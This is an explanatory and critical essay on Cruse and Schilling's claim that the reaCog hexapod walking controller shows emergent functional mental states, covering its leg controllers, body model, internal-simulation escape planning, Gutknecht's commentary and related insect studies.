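# Cruse and Schilling on emergent mental states in the reaCog robot controller

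## The 2015 article and the walking controller it starts from

ReaCog is an artificial neural network that controls a six-legged walking robot modelled on the stick insect. The biologist Holk Cruse and the computer scientist Malte Schilling developed it at Bielefeld University in Germany. In their 2015 article *Mental States as Emergent Properties*, they argued that the network shows functional aspects of emotion, attention, intention, volition and consciousness, although they had designed it to walk and to get itself out of difficult situations, not to have a mind. They claim that words psychologists and philosophers use for minds also fit this machine, but they do not claim that the robot feels anything.

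The article appeared in *Open MIND*, a collection edited by the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Jennifer Windt. Each target article in the collection is followed by another researcher's commentary and a reply. Gutknecht wrote the commentary, *The “Bottom-Up” Approach to Mental Life*, and Cruse and Schilling (2015) mostly agree with it in their three-page reply, *The Bottom-Up Approach*.

The word "consciousness" is too broad for this argument, so Cruse and Schilling distinguish three aspects of it, following the philosopher Ned Block and the psychologist Axel Cleeremans. A system has access consciousness of some content if it can use that content to plan, guide action, reason and report in words. Metacognition, also called reflexive consciousness, is the use of information about one's own internal states. The third aspect is subjective experience, or what a state is like for the one who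 has it. Cruse and Schilling set this aside because they think it always accompanies the right functions.

Cruse and Schilling had published much of this two years earlier in *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?* (2013, *Frontiers in Psychology*). There they described the network and credited it with attention, intention, volition and some aspects of access consciousness, but said it did not have metacognition. The 2015 article adds a discussion of emotions and softens the denial of metacognition, largely because of extensions that Cruse and Schilling had sketched but not yet built into the complete network.

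### Building first, naming afterwards

Cruse and Schilling begin with a reactive system, a controller that uses each stored behaviour only in the context it belongs to. They then add what it needs to plan ahead, which is a way of trying out a movement on an internal model of the body while the real body stays still. Only when this system is complete do they ask which terms from the psychological literature apply to it. They don't follow the usual approach of starting from a definition of consciousness and looking for a mechanism that satisfies it, because they see no generally accepted definition.

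In their reply to Gutknecht, Cruse and Schilling trace the idea to the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a system only when we can construct it, and further back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico. They also explain that when a term fits badly, either the term needs a more precise definition or the network lacks something. If the network lacks something, they can change it and try again. The writer Manuela Lenzen therefore called reaCog a "concept clarifying machine".

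This procedure is attractive because the designers know every artificial neuron and connection weight, so a disagreement over whether reaCog has intentions cannot be about hidden facts of the machine. But the literature offers several definitions of each term, and a sympathetic reader can probably find one that fits the network once it is fixed. This worry matters least for the walking patterns, which anyone can check by counting the feet on the ground.

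### One controller per leg

The reactive part of reaCog is called Walknet. Schilling, Hoinville and colleagues (2013) present it in *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* as a hypothesis that summarizes many experiments on stick insect walking. It is not a map of the insect's nervous system. Its artificial neurons have graded outputs, like nerve cells that do not fire spikes.

Each leg has its own controller, and no central unit moves the legs. Each controller is always in one of two states, swing or stance. During swing, a small network called Swing-net lifts the foot and carries it forward to a target close behind the leg in front. During stance, another small network, Stance-net, keeps the foot on the ground while the leg carries part of the weight and pushes the body along.

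Motivation units determine which of these networks drives the leg. A motivation unit is an artificial neuron whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies the output of the network it belongs to. Swing-net, for example, has no effect on the leg when its unit is at 0 and its full effect when the unit is at 1. The swing and stance units of a leg inhibit each other, so one becomes active and suppresses the other.

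While a leg is in mid-air, its swing unit is active and suppresses the stance unit. When the foot touches the ground, a contact sensor excites the stance unit, which shuts the swing unit off. The leg then moves backwards relative to the body until it reaches a rear limit, where the swing unit takes over again. The rhythm comes from the leg touching the ground and reaching its rear limit, not from a clock.

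The network also has motivation units at a higher level than those of the single leg, with one for each leg as a whole, one for walking, and one each for forward and backward. "Forward" and "backward" inhibit each other, while "walk" is active together with either. Because the units excite and inhibit one another in loops, the network settles into attractor states, which are stable patterns of activity that a stray signal does not easily disrupt. The current state also determines the effect of a signal. A touch on the front of a swinging leg makes the leg draw back and lift higher, as if over an obstacle, but the same touch during stance has no such effect.

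The body would soon fall if its six legs stepped independently, so a few coordination rules connect neighbouring legs. Cruse and other researchers worked out several of these rules by disturbing single legs of insects on a slippery surface, where one leg cannot pull on another through the ground. Three of the rules move a leg's rear limit, either backward to delay the next swing or forward to start it sooner.

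- Rule 1: while a leg swings, and for a short time afterwards, the leg in front of it stays down.
- Rule 2: soon after a leg has landed, the leg in front of it and the leg opposite get a push towards lifting off. In the program this push comes 270 milliseconds after the start of stance and lasts 50.
- Rule 3: a leg that has travelled far enough back in its stance prompts the leg behind it, or the one opposite, to lift.
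- Rule 4: a swinging leg takes the present position of the leg in front as its target, which lets it reuse a foothold that the other leg has already found.

Legs also influence one another mechanically, through the body and the ground, and Walknet relies on this as much as on the rules.

### A puppet pulled by its head

Deciding when a leg steps is only part of the job. The controller also has to bend the right joints by the right amounts, and here it has too many options. Each leg has three joints, which makes 18 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The joints between the body segments add four. Fixing the body's position in space takes three numbers and fixing its orientation takes three more, so the sum is

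6 × 3 + 4 − 6 = 16.

Sixteen degrees of freedom remain for the controller to decide, so many combinations of joint angles would put the body in the same place, and the controller must select one at every moment. (The 2017 paper *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* leaves out the joints between the segments and gets 18 − 6 = 12.) The legs in stance must also move in coordination, since they all stand on the same ground and support the same body.

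Cruse and Schilling deal with this through a body model, a recurrent network that represents the robot's own geometry. It consists of six small networks for the legs and a seventh for the body as a whole. They compare it to a marionette pulled by its head in the direction the robot should go. The feet in stance stay where they are, the body moves forward, and the joints bend as needed to keep the limbs attached. The controller reads these joint changes from the model and sends them to the real motors. Pulling the puppet to one side makes the robot walk a curve, and pulling it from the rear makes it walk backwards.

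The same network can correct faulty sensor readings, because it settles on the most likely posture that the body's geometry allows. It can also predict where a given set of joint angles will put the feet, and planning depends on that ability.

The puppet has less biological support than the leg controllers. Schilling and colleagues write that there are "no hints" that insects use such a model. They also describe a version of Walknet without one, in which the joints that move the leg along continue whatever movement the rest of the body imposes on them, so that coordination comes from the physical connection through the body and the ground. Cruse and Schilling accept that they cannot claim such a model for insects, but they point out that insects predict the results of movements and combine signals from different senses. The University of Groningen's *New publication in Biological Cybernetics*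 (2026) announces a study in which Thomas van der Veen, Volker Dürr and Elisabetta Chicca investigate how insects may build an internal representation of their body from local sensory signals alone.

### A gait that nobody stored

A fast-walking insect uses the tripod gait, in which the front and hind legs of one side swing together with the middle leg of the other side while the remaining three legs support the body. At lower speeds at least four legs are on the ground at any time, and at the lowest speeds at least five. Walknet reproduces all these patterns, and the experimenter has to change only the walking speed.

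Schilling and colleagues explain the effect by a delay that stays roughly constant. On each side of the body, the hind leg lifts first, the middle leg lifts after a delay *d*, and the front leg lifts after 2*d*. Let *T* be the time between two lift-offs of the same leg. In slow walking, *T* is much longer than 2*d*, so a wave of steps runs from back to front and then all three legs stand until the hind leg lifts again. Faster walking shortens the stance and therefore *T*. When *T* has shrunk to 2*d*, the hind leg lifts again just as the front leg lifts, and the middle leg lifts half a cycle away from both. Opposite legs alternate at this speed, so the middle leg on the other side lifts together with them, which produces the tripod gait. The delays in the simulation agree well with those the biologist D. Graham measured in stick insects, except that the time scales differ by a factor of about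 two.

In another run, Cruse and Schilling start the simulated walker in a bad posture, with the left and right legs of each pair in the same position. In normal walking, opposite legs alternate. The walker sets off in something like a gallop. After about six steps it is walking in the usual pattern for a slow insect, even though the program has no routine for recovering from bad postures.

Other researchers have built gaits into their controllers. *Decentralized control of insect walking* (Schilling and Cruse, 2020) mentions a controller by Silvia Daun-Gruhn and Tibor Tóth that uses separate networks for the tripod gait and for the slower gait with four legs on the ground. Walknet's designers, by contrast, did not store the tripod gait.

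Schilling and colleagues did store a good deal else, though. They tuned the weights by hand or trained them until the network matched the behaviour of insects. They also made the delay in rule 1 and the trigger point in rule 3 depend on walking speed, drawing on Graham's studies of freely walking animals for rule 3. The program therefore includes values from animals that walk in a tripod gait, although the gait itself is not programmed. *Self-organized attractoring in locomoting animals and robots* (2024) presents a simulated hexapod that walks stably with less built in. It has four muscles per leg and 24 separate control loops, none of which connects directly to another, and its legs coordinate entirely through the body.

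Later work has strengthened the case that gaits can arise without gait programs. Schilling and Cruse's neuroWalknet, which has more detailed neurons and opposing muscles, produced the whole range of gaits from a single speed input, along with curves and backward walking. It did so without the built-in rhythm generators that many biologists consider necessary, though at the lowest speed one run needed more than 240 seconds to reach a stable pattern. *neuroWalknet, a controller for hexapod walking allowing for context dependent behavior* (Schilling and Cruse, 2023) extended the controller to reflexes within a single leg. In *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller* (2020), Schilling, Konen and colleagues found that a simulated hexapod with separate leg controllers learned to walk faster and better than one with a single controller for the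 whole body.

### What "emergent" claims

Cruse and Schilling call the gaits emergent, and the rest of their argument depends on what they mean by the word. They claim only weak emergence, in which a property seems at first glance impossible to explain from the parts of the system, but a closer look shows that it follows from them. A strongly emergent property is one that nobody could explain, even in principle, from the parts and their connections.

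Navinet, their ant-inspired navigation network, is an example. Other researchers had assumed that insects need a map in their heads to navigate as they do. Navinet reproduces several of the same results without a map, so the map was an extra assumption observers made about the whole animal.

Gutknecht explains the problems with claiming a stronger form of emergence. In this stronger sense, an emergent property is unpredictable in principle and also has causal powers of its own, through which it affects the parts it came from. Philosophers call this downward causation. If it occurred, the laws of physics would not be enough to explain even physical events. Gutknecht then presents an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose that a feeling of thirst causes a certain pattern of brain activity, N. If thirst is emergent, some set of lower-level properties gives rise to it, and whenever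 those are present, so is the thirst. But if thirst is always followed by N, then those lower-level properties are always followed by N as well. They are enough to cause N, so the thirst contributes nothing to causing it.

This is no loss for the tripod gait, because the rules, the sensors and the ground make the legs lift, and nobody would say that the gait itself does.

Gutknecht also finds a different notion in the article, which he calls implementational emergence: a property is emergent if the designers did not explicitly build it in. This is largely independent of weak emergence, since a property that nobody built in may be easy to predict, and a built-in one may surprise an inexperienced observer. Weak emergence in Gutknecht's sense depends on who is judging, so the tripod gait is no longer weakly emergent for a reader who has followed the arithmetic with *d* and *T* and can predict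 it. It is still implementationally emergent, because the designers did not build it in. By the same test, Cruse and Schilling do not count the body model or the ability to simulate movements internally as emergent, because they built in both on purpose.

Gutknecht observes that it is "not particularly notable" in itself that an artificial system has emergent properties in either of these senses. Whether it is notable depends on which properties emerge.

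In their reply, Cruse and Schilling accept both readings and add a third, which they suggest may be what the other two have in common. On this third reading, a phenomenon is emergent if known properties of the network turn out to fit a description at another level. Someone who knows reaCog neuron by neuron may notice that an outside observer would describe some of its behaviour with a word that has no definition at the level of neurons. Their example is "intention". The gaits also fit this account well, because walking patterns in insects form a continuum, and Schilling and Cruse later wrote that discrete gaits exist only "in the eye of the observer".

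This is the least demanding of the three senses, since it requires neither surprise nor any restraint on the designers' part. Even a property that they built in deliberately could qualify. Everything therefore depends on whether the higher-level word really applies. One can check "tripod" independently by comparing the robot's footfalls with those of a stick insect, but there is no such record for "intention", so the answer depends on the definition one uses. Cruse and Schilling take theirs from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie and the psychologist Thomas Goschke.

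## A robot about to fall: planning, attention and volition

Cruse and Schilling apply those definitions mainly to how reaCog gets out of a bad posture. In one such posture, the left hind leg has travelled so far back that it has to lift, while the left middle leg and the right hind leg both stand far forward. The centre of mass lies well to the rear, and if the left hind leg lifts, the robot tips over backwards because the remaining feet on the ground are too far forward to support it. A backward step with the left middle leg would put a foot nearer the centre of mass. The network has a stored procedure for such a step, but Walknet uses it only in backward walking.

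In *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* (2017), Schilling and Cruse simulated a case of this kind from start to finish. Walknet does not end up in such a posture in undisturbed walking, so they induced it by shifting the landing targets of the left middle and right hind legs forward by a third of a step. An insect that reaches ahead for a foothold among twigs can get into a similar position, but a stick insect stays stable because its feet grip the ground. The robot's feet have no grip, so it needs another solution.

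### How the network looks for a way out

The process starts with a problem detector, in this study a stability sensor, which becomes active as soon as the swing unit of the left hind leg switches on, before the robot starts to fall. Its signal flips a switch between the controller and the motors. The leg controllers keep working as before, but their commands now go to the body model while the real body stands still. During this internal simulation, the leg controllers receive the model's joint angles instead of readings from the real joints, so the controller can walk the model just as it would walk the robot.

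Simulating the step that caused the alarm would not help, so the same signal also starts a search for a different behaviour. The search takes place in the attention controller, which has three layers, each with one unit for every motivation unit. In the spreading activation layer, the units are arranged in roughly the same order as the legs. The problem detector excites the units nearest to the leg with the problem, and activity spreads outwards, with random noise added. Nearby behaviours therefore tend to be chosen first, on the assumption that a solution often lies close to the problem.

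Each of these units excites a partner in the winner-take-all layer, where all units inhibit one another until only one stays active. Behaviours already in progress cannot win, because their motivation units suppress their partners in this layer. A last layer records the behaviours the network has already tried and blocks them from winning again.

The winner switches on its motivation unit, and the behaviour runs on the body model for 400 iterations of the program, which is 4 seconds or three to four steps. If the model's own problem detector becomes active, the search continues. The network does not have to store the starting posture, because the real body has not moved and its sensors still supply the right values. If the model's detector stays inactive, the switch goes back and the robot carries out the behaviour. This is still a test, because the body model includes geometry but not forces,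 so a plan that works on the model can fail on the robot. A new alarm would then start the whole search again.

### One escape and two hundred disturbed walks

In the example run, the walker had settled into a regular gait by about 500 iterations, and the alarm came at iteration 580, or 5.8 seconds. The first behaviour to win was a stance movement of the left hind leg, the leg that needed to lift. This behaviour was close to the source of the alarm, and it was available because the leg's swing unit had just taken over from its stance unit. The stance movement did not help. The controller holds back forward movement for 100 iterations after an alarm, and the model stood safely for that second, but when it moved off, the leg had to lift again and the model's detector became active.

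The second attempt tested a backward swing of the left middle leg. In the model, the leg came down further back and helped carry the body, the left hind leg swung forward, and the walk continued without another alarm. The robot then carried out the same movement. Its execution did not exactly match the simulation, because the right middle leg was close to its rear limit and a slight passive movement set off a swing on the robot. The plan still worked, and the robot returned to a stable gait after about one more step. The planner had contributed a single step in an unusual direction, and Walknet's coordination rules adjusted all the other legs to it.

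Schilling and Cruse then ran two series of walks to see how often the walker needs this help. In 100 runs, they picked a random leg at a random moment in the first ten seconds and shifted the target of its next swing forward by about 5 centimetres, again a third of a step. The walker never became unstable. The coordination rules made the displaced leg lift earlier, and in most cases a stable pattern returned after one step.

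In another 100 runs they displaced two legs. Walknet kept the robot stable without help in 92 of these. In the other eight the robot became unstable, always when a middle leg and the diagonally opposite hind leg had been displaced and the other hind leg was about to lift. The attention controller found a solution in all eight.

The robot's six legs form 15 pairs, and only the two that combine a middle leg with the diagonally opposite hind leg are dangerous. If every pair was equally likely, about 13 of the 100 runs contained a dangerous pair. Eight runs went wrong, which is more than half of those 13. The reactive controller alone is therefore not good enough for this disturbance.

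The series provide less evidence about whether the robot needs internal simulation to escape. In two of the eight cases, slowing down was enough, because it gave a leg that was already in the air time to land. In the others, either the middle leg in front of the stuck one or the opposite hind leg stepped backwards. Schilling and Cruse did not compare the planner with a simpler remedy, such as a fixed rule to stop and move the neighbouring leg back. They do report that the system rejected some movements that they would have expected to work but that led to conflicts a few steps later. A fixed rule would probably have missed those conflicts.

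The 2017 study used no physical robot. "The robot" in these runs is a physics simulation, and the success counts above all come from it. The planner does seem to have been used on Hector, a physical six-legged robot. Schilling's 2021 thesis, *Decentralization and Hierarchical Organization for Control of Adaptive and Cognitive Behavior*, presents the system as applied to Hector in a climbing task, with the detailed analysis done in simulation. *From Adaptive Locomotion to Predictive Action Selection* (Schilling, Paskarbeit and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the planner in three scenarios with uncertain footholds and describes its plans as ones "to be executed on the real robot". That phrase is weak evidence of a physical test, because the 2017 paper also calls its simulated walker the "real robot".

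In *ReaCog* (2016), Schilling also applied the method to a walker that had lost a middle leg. There, the system has to change the coordination rules between the legs to find a new gait.

### Why planning counts as cognition

Schilling and Cruse call reaCog cognitive because it can plan ahead, which is how McFarland and Bösser define cognition in their 1993 book *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*. Schilling and Cruse prefer this definition to ones so loose that even bacteria qualify. Under this definition, a network that picks a behaviour from another context and tries it out on the ground is using trial and error, as insects do. The system counts as cognitive only because it can try the behaviour on its body model, an ability that Schilling and Cruse think insects most probably lack. They call this *Probehandeln*, or trial action, a term borrowed from Freud.

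The added machinery is small. The walking controller itself does the walking during a simulation, so the legs need no separate planner. In 2013, Cruse and Schilling compared the addition to a parasite, which cannot function without its host. By the 2017 count it comes to about six units plus the three layers, and Schilling and Cruse conclude that a nervous system does not have to be large to plan ahead. The conclusion holds for reaCog's kind of planning, which inserts one extra behaviour and looks a few steps ahead but does not put together a series of unusual steps.

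McFarland and Bösser's definition is so short that it also covers other machines, such as a chess program, which plans ahead. Cruse and Schilling discuss chess programs as a possible objection to their claim about access consciousness. They answer that a chess program always works within one context, while reaCog can take a behaviour from one context and use it in another. This difference is real, but it concerns where the candidate moves come from. That is not part of the definition, so the chess program still counts as cognitive.

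The computer scientist Pat Langley and colleagues named 14 requirements for a cognitive system. Schilling and Cruse find seven of them in reaCog, including prediction and problem solving. The missing seven include sorting sensory input into categories, remembering episodes and using symbols.

ReaCog also does not store the solutions it finds. Cruse and Schilling write in one passage of the 2015 article that the system stores a successful behaviour in long-term memory, but they later say that they have not yet implemented this, and the 2017 version could not do it either. A robot that got into the same posture a minute later would have to search again from the beginning. Cruse and Schilling compare the search to Darwinian evolution, with the noise supplying mutations and the simulation testing their fitness. The lack of storage weakens this comparison, because nothing is inherited.

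### Attention to movements

Cruse and Schilling follow the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan in defining attention as an ongoing process of selection in perception. A stimulus can drive this selection from the bottom up, or an internal state can control it from the top down.

Cruse and Schilling find bottom-up attention inside each leg controller, because once the leg touches the ground and stance begins, only signals relevant to stance have an effect. Navinet, the navigation network, is an example of top-down attention. On the way to a food source, it responds only to that source's landmarks, and it can switch to another context only after the source turns out to be empty. They also consider the search for an escape a special type of top-down attention, which is why they named the attention controller as they did.

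The leg and the landmarks fit the definition reasonably well, and neither involves planning. The attention controller fits it worst, because it selects a movement rather than something to perceive. Schilling and Cruse draw this distinction when they compare reaCog with GNOSIS, a model based on the anatomy of the human brain. They write that GNOSIS uses attention to control perception, whereas reaCog uses it to support the search. Yet they rely on the attention controller to show that reaCog meets Langley's requirement of attention, which is about selecting sensory input.

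This kind of attention was built in, so it is not emergent in the sense of being undesigned. Cruse and Schilling say that the explicit function of the winner-take-all layer is to narrow the search and select a single behaviour.

### Volition and the added noise

Goschke defines voluntary actions as "not fully determined by the immediate stimulus situation" and as dependent on intended goals and anticipated effects. Cruse and Schilling add that an outside observer cannot predict such actions. They think volition may apply to reaCog because the robot's posture and sensor readings do not determine which behaviour it will end up with. In the 2017 paper they write that even an observer who could monitor all the internal states could not predict the choice.

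The unpredictability comes from the noise that Cruse and Schilling added to the spreading activation layer. Without it, the network would probably still find a way out, since a failed behaviour cannot win twice, but it would try the candidates in the same order every time, so an observer could predict the escape. Nothing relevant to volition would have changed, because the network would still accept or reject each behaviour according to its predicted result. Noise could make a thermostat unpredictable too, and nobody would say that it had gained a will. In a computer simulation, the noise presumably comes from a pseudorandom number generator, so anyone who knew its starting value could predict the choice.

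Cruse and Schilling's better argument, already made in their 2013 article, is that the decision is not purely random because the system tests each proposal in simulation and then on the body. In the example run, the stance movement failed because the model predicted a fall, and the backward step passed because the model predicted none. The choice therefore depended on anticipated effects, as Goschke's definition requires.

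Intended goals are harder to find. The escape network does not represent a posture or place that the robot should reach. It accepts any behaviour that keeps the problem detector inactive for four seconds, which is a goal only in a very minimal sense.

### Intentions for the present

Pacherie distinguishes future-directed intentions, present-directed intentions and motor intentions. Motor intentions guide the details of a movement. Cruse and Schilling attribute them to the reactive controller because it selects behaviours that suit the context. They find present-directed intentions in the choices of the attention controller.

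Cruse and Schilling do not claim that reaCog has future-directed intentions, since it deals only with problems that arise in its current walking. The body model cannot control the walking robot and run a simulation at the same time, so the robot has to stop to plan, and the network has no memory for storing a problem for later. They expect that a version that could plan with Navinet would also have future-directed intentions.

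Pacherie describes present-directed intentions as being under "conscious" or "rational" control, which creates a difficulty for the claim that reaCog has them. If the control must be conscious, reaCog needs consciousness before it can have such an intention, so the intention cannot be evidence of consciousness. The claim then depends on the control being "rational", which here means that the system drops a behaviour when its model predicts a fall.

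The criteria for motor intentions are much easier to meet. Cruse and Schilling also cite Goschke's account of intentions as causal preconditions that explain why a stimulus triggers one action and not another. Walknet has such preconditions, since the effect of a touch depends on whether the leg is in swing or stance. But a vending machine has them too, because pressing a button delivers a drink only if there is enough credit in the machine.

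Cruse and Schilling say that intentions require goal-directed action, which would rule out some of these cases. Their best example is again Navinet, where particular units stand for the nest and for each food source, and the active unit directs the whole journey. But when they wrote the article, they had tested Navinet and Walknet only separately, so the part of the system with explicit goals had not yet worked together with the part that plans an escape.

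### What the designers put in

Cruse and Schilling do not count the body model and internal simulation as emergent in reaCog, though they add that both might qualify if they had evolved without a designer. By the same reasoning, if cognition is the ability to plan ahead, and they built that ability on purpose, then cognition is not emergent in reaCog either. Their claims about volition and present-directed intentions rest on the same machinery, so these states can be emergent only in the weak sense that psychological terms turn out to fit a mechanism the designers already understood.

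The escape itself is a better candidate for emergence. Schilling and Cruse had a backward step of the middle leg in mind as a sensible solution, but they did not store it as the answer to this posture, and in other runs the network found a different one. No part of the network contains the backward step, just as none contains the tripod gait, although the designers supplied the parts and could foresee both results.

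## Happiness, access consciousness and theory of mind: the claims and the published commentary

Cruse and Schilling's account of emotion builds on the same search for an escape. They take happiness as their example from the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (happiness, anger, disgust, sadness, fear and surprise). A happy person, they suggest, is open to new ideas, not too critical, and willing to try something unconventional. Two changes would make reaCog behave similarly. More noise and faster spreading in the spreading activation layer would bring in behaviours further from the source of the problem. A higher threshold in the problem detectors would let the robot carry on in postures that now trigger them, so it would take more risks. Cruse and Schilling expect these changes to increase "creativity", meaning the ability to find new ideas for possible solutions. To support the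 first change, they cite a study by Dreisbach and Goschke, who found that positive feelings broaden people's attention.

The two adjustments partly work against each other. The robot searches for an unusual movement only after a problem detector has become active, so with a higher threshold it would search less often and have fewer chances to find anything new. If the threshold were also higher when the robot tests plans on its body model, more plans would pass, including bad ones. Cruse and Schilling report no simulation with either setting, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

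Nothing in reaCog currently makes these adjustments. That would take an extra network, perhaps a single unit, that responds to favourable situations by changing the noise and the thresholds, and Cruse and Schilling say they have not introduced one. Happiness is therefore an odd example of an emergent property, because the robot doesn't have it now and adding the unit would mean building it in on purpose.

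They also try a second description of emotion, which needs no new parts. The psychologist Albert Mehrabian places every emotional state on three scales: pleasure, arousal and dominance. Cruse and Schilling match pleasure with fulfilled expectations, as when the search finds a solution or a swinging leg reaches its target. They match arousal with the narrowing of attention to the site of a problem, and dominance with the switch from reacting to planning. ReaCog does have all of these features, but the terms lose most of their usual meaning when defined this way, since a lift that stops at the right floor also fulfils an expectation in this sense.

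Cruse and Schilling claim that different accounts of what emotions do can be mapped onto the network, but they write that they "are not arguing that reaCog has emotions." In the abstract, however, they list emotions among the mental states that "can be observed" in the network.

### Gutknecht's three constraints

Aaron Gutknecht, of Goethe University in Frankfurt, wrote the only commentary on the article in *Open MIND* and considers the approach "well worth pursuing". He likes that it can explain an ability in terms of the parts that produce it and the order in which they act. He is also convinced by the evolutionary suggestion that a reactive animal with a body model would need no separate module to plan, only a way to disconnect its existing controllers from its body. He proposes three constraints that such explanations should meet if they are to teach us anything about humans and other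 animals.

One of Gutknecht's objections is that Cruse and Schilling need adequate matching criteria. They compare a machine with an organism twice, first when they check that Walknet walks like a stick insect and again when they apply a psychological term to the finished network. Each time, they need a way to tell whether two behaviours are similar enough for the comparison to count as evidence, and this gets harder the more the two bodies differ. Gutknecht's example is happiness. Happy people take more risks, and so would reaCog with a higher threshold for detecting problems, but the similarity is evidence only if both show the same kind of risk-taking. I think this objection is right and can be extended. Desperate people also take risks, and so do people with numb feet, who seem the closest match for a robot whose problem detector has become less sensitive.

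The same question arises for a parallel with athletes, which Gutknecht mentions without criticizing. Beilock and colleagues found that trained athletes perform a practised movement worse when they concentrate on it than when something distracts them. Cruse and Schilling suggest that something similar could happen in reaCog if a higher-level unit switched on the attention controller during a routine behaviour, because this might start a learning process and spoil a module that already worked. But reaCog has neither that unit nor that kind of learning, so they are comparing a measured effect in people with a guess about a future version of the network.

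Gutknecht's constraint of biological plausibility, which he applies leniently, requires that the animal could reasonably be using a similar mechanism. ReaCog's artificial neurons do not fire spikes, and some researchers think that consciousness depends on synchronized spikes, but Gutknecht considers this minor because Cruse and Schilling want to know how functional parts interact, whatever those parts are made of. In their reply, Cruse and Schilling agree and add that non-spiking neurons exist in both vertebrates and invertebrates and are less well known mainly because they are harder to study. Neither side discusses the body model, which all the planning depends on and which has much weaker biological support than the leg controllers.

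The remaining constraint is transparency. Someone who builds a very intelligent robot may end up with a second system that nobody understands, and the risk is high for researchers looking for properties they did not design. Cruse and Schilling answer that they can at least analyse a network mathematically when they know all its details. They also doubt that the problem will arise often, since a network as simple as reaCog already seems to reach the level of intention, volition and consciousness. This second answer assumes that those words apply to reaCog, which the matching criteria were supposed to establish.

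### Anxious crayfish and helpless flies

On happiness itself, Cruse and Schilling concede that their example is "sketchy". They offer two cases from animal research as better founded.

The first is a 2014 study of crayfish by Fossat and colleagues. Crayfish normally explore the lit parts of their surroundings, but they avoided them after stress or a dose of the signalling chemical serotonin. Drugs that relieve anxiety in mammals abolished the avoidance. The behaviour outlasted the stress, so the researchers compared it to anxiety rather than fear. In *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish* (2017), Bacqué-Cazenave, Cattaert and colleagues, members of the same group, report that crayfish that won a fight often kept attacking the losers, which then showed the same anxiety-like behaviour, and that an anti-anxiety drug again removed it. Cruse and Schilling conclude that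 an emotion-like state in reaCog might change the thresholds of the local competitions between behaviours, as well as the global search.

In the second case, Yang and colleagues (2013) exposed fruit flies to heat they could not escape, and the flies became passive after various failed attempts. Psychologists call this learned helplessness and use it as an animal model of depression. Cruse and Schilling write that freezing activity in reaCog's spreading activation layer could produce learned helplessness in the robot.

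Two of the researchers behind the heat study later studied what makes the flies passive. Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, put pairs of flies in separate small chambers. Whenever the "master" fly stopped walking for more than a second, both flies received electric shocks until it moved again. The "yoked" fly got the same shocks at the same times but had no control over them. After 20 minutes, the researchers stopped the shocks and watched the flies for ten minutes. The yoked flies walked less and more slowly and took longer pauses, while the master flies behaved like flies that had never been shocked. The lack of control therefore seems to cause the passivity. In a further experiment, yoked flies that were given control over the shocks walked like the masters within 20 minutes.

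These are good reasons to think that small nervous systems can have emotion-like states, but Gutknecht had asked about the robot. The animal researchers had the kind of matching criteria he wanted: a drug with a known effect in mammals and a partner that received identical shocks. Cruse and Schilling have no such test for reaCog. They show only that one could change the network to behave somewhat like an anxious crayfish or a helpless fly.

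Even that is doubtful in the fly's case. The spreading activation layer only matters once the robot has a problem, so freezing it would stop the robot from finding new escapes but should leave its ordinary walking unchanged. The yoked flies walked less even when nothing was wrong. They also became passive, and recovered, because of what happened to them. Batsching and colleagues infer that a fly tracks whether its escape response works. ReaCog doesn't track this, so an experimenter would have to freeze the layer. A version that did track it could go through the same master-and-yoked procedure as the flies, which would be a real answer to Gutknecht.

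### The list for access consciousness

Cruse and Schilling have a stronger case for access consciousness, because they have a list of conditions to check. The list comes from Cleeremans's 2005 review, *Computational correlates of consciousness*, which follows Block. Cleeremans names planning, guiding action, verbal report, reasoning and judgment, but Cruse and Schilling leave out judgment.

ReaCog clearly plans, though only a single extra step. It also meets the condition of guiding action, because a behaviour that passes the test on the body model then drives the legs.

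To enable verbal report, Cruse and Schilling propose adding "Word-nets", small networks that can each pronounce or recognize one word. Every Word-net has its own motivation unit, which is connected in both directions to the unit for the word's meaning, so "walk" is connected to the unit for walking. The whole system is in one of two states. In the "Perceive" state, hearing "walk" excites the walking unit and may start the robot walking. In the "Report" state, the signal runs the other way, and an active walking unit can make the robot say "walk". Only one word can be selected at a time, so the robot would talk in one-word sentences.

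In the section on access consciousness, Cruse and Schilling write that verbal report is "currently not a part of reaCog" but could in principle be added. In the discussion a few pages later, they list the ability to follow spoken commands and report on internal states among the system's properties, and conclude that it fulfils everything on Cleeremans's list except reasoning. They describe no work in between that would justify the change. In their 2013 paper, they had called the Word-nets "quite speculative" because they had not tested them. In 2017 they still listed the use of symbols among the things reaCog lacked.

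Even working Word-nets might not produce the right kind of report. Cleeremans's list is meant to separate conscious contents from unconscious ones, which a person cannot report. Cruse and Schilling say that the behaviours involved in routine walking are not part of access consciousness, because the attention controller has not selected them. Yet the motivation units for those behaviours are active during walking, and in the Report state any active unit can trigger its word. The robot could therefore say "swing" during an ordinary step, and its reports would not distinguish what it attends to from what it does automatically.

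Cruse and Schilling say that reaCog lacks the last item, reasoning. They point to researchers who think that even mathematical thinking develops from the ability to solve motor problems, but reaCog solves only motor problems. As built, the network therefore meets two of the four conditions.

### Availability without a workspace

Cruse and Schilling give most weight to a further property, global availability, which they take from global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed this theory, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned it into a model of the brain. According to the theory, many specialized processes work in parallel without consciousness. Their contents compete for access to a shared workspace, and the winning content becomes conscious because the workspace broadcasts it to many other processes. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulations,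 a weak or short stimulus produces a response that soon dies away, while a strong or long one triggers activity that sustains itself and suppresses competing activity.

Cruse and Schilling compared reaCog with the workspace model in detail in 2013. The workspace model has about a hundred times as many neurons, and they are realistic spiking neurons, but it outputs only simple go or no-go signals. ReaCog's neurons are crude, but they control a complicated body. In both models, candidates compete until only one wins. This takes time, so attended behaviour is slower than automatic behaviour.

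The difference Cruse and Schilling stress is that reaCog has no separate "theater" in which a copy of the winning content appears. When a backward step wins, the attention controller switches on the motivation unit that always controls backward steps, and the network that normally carries out the step runs on the body model. They therefore say that the existing modules, the body model and the attention controller together form the workspace, and that access consciousness belongs to the whole system rather than to any single part. The design shows that a system can use a stored ability in a new context without copying it.

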